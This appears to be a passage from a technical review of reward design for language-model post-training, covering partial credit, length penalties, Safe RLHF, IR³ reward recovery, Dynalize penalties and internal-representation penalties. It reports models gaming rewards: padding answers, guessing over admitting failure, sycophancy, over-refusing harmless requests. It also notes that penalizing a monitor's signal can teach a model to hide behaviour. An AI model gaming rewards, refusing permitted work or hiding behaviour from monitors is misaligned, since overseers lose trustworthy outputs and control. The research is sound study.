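Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer a reply 73% of the time if its reward is 1 higher than the alternative's. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, the language model almost always gives that reply, even though people chose the alternative more than a quarter of the time. In this way, a phrase that people only mildly prefer can spread to most replies.

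The penalty depends on how unusual a reply is, not whether it is bad. Suppose a harmful reply has a reference probability of one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 points above the rest. With β at 0.5, its probability rises to about 2%. If the mistake is 10 points, the probability rises to 99.8%. The penalty also limits the probability of excellent replies that the reference model rarely produces, and a reply with a reference probability of zero stays at zero.

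The formula describes the best policy, which training may not reach. A reward drawn at random favours no reply, so by the formula the best policy is the reference model itself. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found that training with random rewards still changed models. A version of the model OLMo 3 fell from 86% to about 32% on a test of school mathematics after training on 100 mathematics prompts with such rewards, while its general knowledge hardly changed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at mathematics after similar training. Clay and colleagues suggest that training samples likely replies most often, and so reinforces them most by chance. This would help only if the likely replies are right. A better test score after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward measured anything useful.

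### Checked answers and partial credit

A *verifiable reward* comes from a program that can check the result, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one or running unit tests. Its weakness is that a model rarely gets a reward if it almost never succeeds. Clay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single competition problem, whose answer, 117, is the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation. The model answered correctly in 3.9% of attempts before training and 10.2% after training with a reward for the right answer only.

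They then added partial credit. A larger language model checked each attempt for five steps, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, or 0.60 in all. The right answer, 117, earned 1 regardless of the steps, and 118, which comes from counting one pair twice, earned 0.6. An attempt that looped without reaching 117 lost 0.3, and one that didn't end with its answer in a marked box lost 0.5. The program raised negative totals to zero.

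| Attempt | Total before the floor | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the box | 1 | 1 |
| First four steps, wrong number in the box | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| The same, with loops | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First four steps, no box | −0.15 | 0 |
| First four steps, no box, with loops | −0.45 | 0 |
| First step only, no box, with loops | −0.75 | 0 |
| Blank reply | −0.5 | 0 |

(The second row assumes that the wrong number isn't 118.)

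Once the total reaches zero, further penalties can't lower the reward. Looping lowers the reward by 0.3 in an attempt that has a box and enough credit. In an attempt without a box, it lowers the reward by at most 0.1, and not at all if the credit for steps is 0.5 or less. Many training programs score a reply by its reward minus the average reward for replies to the same prompt. If every reply gets zero, such a program learns nothing from that prompt, even if some replies were much worse than others. The floor is still useful, because without it a blank reply would score higher (−0.5) than a clumsy attempt (−0.75).

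With this scheme, the model solved the problem in 92.2% of attempts. This was only one problem, and the designers already knew every useful step. Clay and colleagues also tried a version of the model that they had first trained to avoid the right answer, 117. It never gave 117, but its average reward rose to about 0.6, the most an attempt can earn without that answer.

For tasks without a checkable answer, a designer can have a model score each reply, with or without a written rubric, but the scoring model introduces its own errors. When Lian and colleagues rewarded only the descriptions that a model judged most faithful to the video, performance fell below that of the untrained policy. They suspect that the scoring model captures human preferences poorly.

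### Charging for length

In another experiment by Clay and colleagues, a model had to produce a film quotation. They gave a reward of 1 for including the quotation and, to discourage rambling, deducted the number of surplus tokens divided by the maximum reply length, up to a limit of 0.5. Surplus text that fills 20% of the maximum length leaves a reward of 0.8, while 50% and 90% both leave 0.5, so the penalty does not discourage adding more text once the surplus reaches 50%.

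Lian and colleagues added a length penalty after seeing their model learn to pad its answers with long lists of emotions. Their accuracy score compares the model's emotion words with human labels and ignores synonyms, so an extra synonym did not lower the score, and any other extra word was another chance to match a label.

Their remedy was to multiply the score by a factor that shrinks when the model lists more words than there are labels. With n words and m labels, they tried three factors:

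| Words and labels | 1 ÷ (n − m + 1) | m ÷ n | ln m ÷ ln n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 words, 3 labels | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 12 words, 3 labels | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 2 words, 1 label | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The logarithmic factor is the harshest when a video has a single label, because ln 1 is zero and one surplus word reduces the score to zero, although Lian and colleagues describe this factor as the loosest. Multiplying also has the same gap as a floor, because an answer that matches no label scores zero however long it is, so adding guesses doesn't lower its score.

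All three factors stopped the padding. The benchmark score was 68.39 without a factor, 68.05 with the logarithm, 67.79 with the ratio and 67.60 with the strictest factor. These differences are small, and in repeated runs the ratio and the logarithm scored about the same. The strictest factor also made the reward deteriorate during training. The benchmark uses the same lenient scoring, so shorter and more readable answers did not raise the score.

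### Learned costs under a written limit

No program can count some harms, such as careless medical advice, but people can recognize them. *Safe RLHF* (2023) therefore asks people to judge helpfulness and harm separately, then fits a reward model to the helpfulness judgements and a cost model to the harm judgements. Training maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost under a limit that a person still has to set. It enforces this limit with a Lagrange multiplier that rises and falls as it did for the robot's collisions.

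A limit on average cost can allow an unsafe reply here too, because the cost model gives safe replies negative costs. If the language model gives nine replies with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero.

A designer can also limit the reward model's mistakes. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) start with a model that has already been through RLHF and try to recover what it learned to pursue. The formula that gives the best policy for a reward can also be used to work out the reward from the policy. If a reply's probability rose from 0.1 to 0.45 with β at 0.5, and the other replies all scored the same, its reward must be 1 higher than theirs. They train a network to pick out the trained model's reply from among four replies by the original model, instead of calculating probabilities, and use the network's scores as the recovered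 reward.

A second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, splits each score into contributions from many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers supply 100 to 500 examples of replies that scored well for bad reasons. A feature counts as suspect if it raises the score on those examples by at least two standard deviations more than it usually does. For a model that wrote too much, 22 features were suspect, all related to padding, restatement, needless caveats and lists. For a model that refused too often, 19 were suspect.

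Beigi and colleagues then retrained the model by dropping the suspect part from the reward, subtracting it with a fixed weight, or keeping its average under a limit of 10–20% of its original level. The table compares these methods with cruder remedies. The first column comes from a test with a known reward, and the others from a test of refusals.

| Method | Learned score minus true score | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
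|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Divergence penalty | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Length penalty | 1.32 | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| Suspect part dropped | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Suspect part subtracted | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Suspect part under a limit | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |

The targeted methods did much better than the general ones, and a fixed weight did about as well as a limit. Fine-tuning the model on its own cleanest replies kept about 80% of the gains with half the computation.

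The recovered reward only approximated the original. Across five known reward models, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although *IR³* claims in its introduction that it was at least 0.89 for all five. The bigger limitation is the set of examples, because somebody has to have noticed a bad habit before the method can find the features behind it.

### Penalties written during training

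The penalties that Baldo and colleagues added to their two reward models came from a language model, which wrote them while training was under way. Their system, Dynalize, gives each reply the reward

r = learned score − 0.5 × (number of active penalties that the reply triggers)

Every five training steps, a large model called the proposer reads 32 recent replies, two to each of 16 prompts. It also receives their scores, the penalties already in force, and whether each reply scored above or below the average for its prompt. It looks for flaws in the high-scoring replies, since the reward model already discourages what the low-scoring ones do. If it finds the same flaw in replies to at least two prompts, it writes a description that a judge can check on a single reply. Another check discards descriptions that repeat an existing penalty, and at most one new penalty takes effect each time. A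 smaller model then judges every reply against all the current penalties. The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled replies triggers it.

The tasks were those already described, writing a clinical counsellor's replies and writing short stories. Scores range from 1 to 6 on the counselling benchmark and from 0 to 100 on the writing benchmark.

| | Counselling, best | Counselling, last | Stories, best | Stories, last |
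|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With Dynalize, the policy ended with lower learned scores (0.92 against 1.00 for counselling and 10.93 against 12.19 for stories) but wrote better by the benchmarks. The largest gain in counselling was on the criterion for natural, unformulaic language, where the late average was 3.66 against 2.52. Benchmark scores still fell slightly from their best values, so the penalties slowed the decline but did not stop it.

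GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also judged both benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same counselling conversations. Late in training, Dynalize led by 0.46 and 0.64 with these judges, compared with 0.45 with GLM 5.2. But each comparison uses one training run per method, and all the judges are language models.

The proposer wrote 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. They targeted habits such as asking several questions at once, breaking up sentences with dashes, telling patients what they had realized before the patients said it, and stretching out sentimental endings. Without penalties, over 90% of counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits by the end of training, and the average reply showed more than four. With Dynalize, the average was below two. Rare habits vanished within a few steps, while the most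 common ones persisted at a low rate.

Habits also spread into the reasoning the model writes before it replies, even though the reward model never scores that reasoning. In story training without penalties, the share of this reasoning that named the prompts' source, an internet forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

Baldo and colleagues tested whether a reward model given the earlier part of a conversation would penalize repetition on its own. They had the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient and scored each reply in context. The benchmark score still rose and then fell without written penalties, but stayed high with them.

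These results are evidence against fixing the list of penalties before training. The proposer was still finding new habits in counselling at step 187 of 200. Replies that opened with "Okay" became more common under Dynalize, just as they did without it, until a penalty covered them. In story training, the system dropped a penalty for excessive length and had to restore it at step 45. After the researchers retrained the reward model, most of the habits that appeared were new. A designer who wrote a list before training would have missed many of these habits. However, no run used the finished list of 20 penalties from the first step, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from updating the list and how much from having one.

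The list can also penalize the same behavior more than once, a problem the robot's designer had with collisions and repairs. Despite the check for duplicates, four of the 20 counselling penalties concern explaining at too much length why an exercise works. If several are active at once, a reply loses 0.5 for each. Some patients may want that explanation. No clinician approves a penalty before it takes effect, so the proposer's standard of good counselling shapes the policy alongside the psychologists' choices.

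### Penalizing a signal inside the model

A judge that reads a reply can see what it contains but not what the model based it on. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalize a quantity measured inside the network. They distinguish what a model *expresses* from what it *relies on*. For example, a program that screens job applications may register an applicant's gender but shouldn't use it to score the application.

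To measure reliance, they collect the network's internal activity on examples with and without a concept. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that stands for the concept. One version of the penalty is

λ × average of (slope × amount)²

The amount is how far the activity on an example lies along that direction, and the slope is how fast the model's output changes along it. If an image contains 3 units of "water background" and each unit adds 2 to the output, the background contributes 6, and the penalty is 36λ. Training can bring the penalty to zero by making the slope zero, so that the model doesn't use the background, or by making the amount zero, so that the model no longer represents it. The penalty is differentiable in the network's parameters, so it can go directly into the loss.

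Fel and colleagues tested such penalties on 2,066 pictures in which every water bird appeared against water and every land bird against land, so the labels didn't indicate whether the bird or the background mattered. For the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy, ordinary training reached 51.6%, while training with the penalties reached between 93% and 97.7%. The network sometimes encoded the background in a new direction that the penalty didn't cover. Recalculating the direction every 50 steps raised accuracy in one comparison from about 85% to 95%.

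The language model experiments measured sycophancy by how often a model abandons its answer when a user says it is wrong. Training on preference pairs had made OLMo 3 more sycophantic, although a model judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the data. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs made little difference. With the penalty above, sycophancy stayed close to its level before this training, and the model kept most of its gains on six benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Other versions of the penalty, which had worked in the bird experiments, failed in the language model experiments.

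After training, the original direction detected sycophancy slightly less well. The probability that it ranked a sycophantic example above an ordinary one fell from 0.981 to 0.931. A newly fitted detector still separated the two kinds of example perfectly.

Fel and colleagues also used a detector's score as a penalty in reinforcement learning, and report less reward hacking with no loss of honest performance. The original detector worked much less well when training could change the internal activity that the detector scored, as well as the choice of replies. Penalizing behaviour that a monitor detects can train a model to hide the behaviour rather than stop it. It is therefore essential to measure the behaviour with something that played no part in training.

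### Whether every new term is a new loophole

Some designers would keep the reward as short as possible because they think a policy can exploit any term they add. The box penalty supports this view. A reply that completes four steps and admits that it can't finish gets zero, while the same reply with an invented number in the box gets 0.35, so the format rule rewards guessing. Lian and colleagues also got worse results from five rewards together than from accuracy and format alone, but they attribute this to interference between the rewards, which is different from exploitation.

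In the film quotation task, Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for text close to the quotation. A small model that initially produced the exact quotation 0.5% of the time reached 10% with the all-or-nothing reward and 49% with partial credit. But a model that had already learned the quotation did worse on exact matches with partial credit, probably because near misses received almost as much reward.

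The evidence on the other side comes mainly from terms that only lower the reward. Dynalize added 35 of them across two tasks, and the benchmarks improved. The length factors in *AffectGPT-RL* stopped the padding with a loss of less than one point. A policy can't earn reward from a penalty, and evading one of Dynalize's penalties saves a reply at most 0.5, which it would have kept anyway without the penalty.

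Penalizing one reply makes every other reply relatively more attractive, as when a large collision penalty keeps a robot parked. Before training, a designer can check for this effect by scoring a few bad replies, including a blank one, a confident guess and an honest admission of failure, with and without the new penalty and seeing which scores highest.
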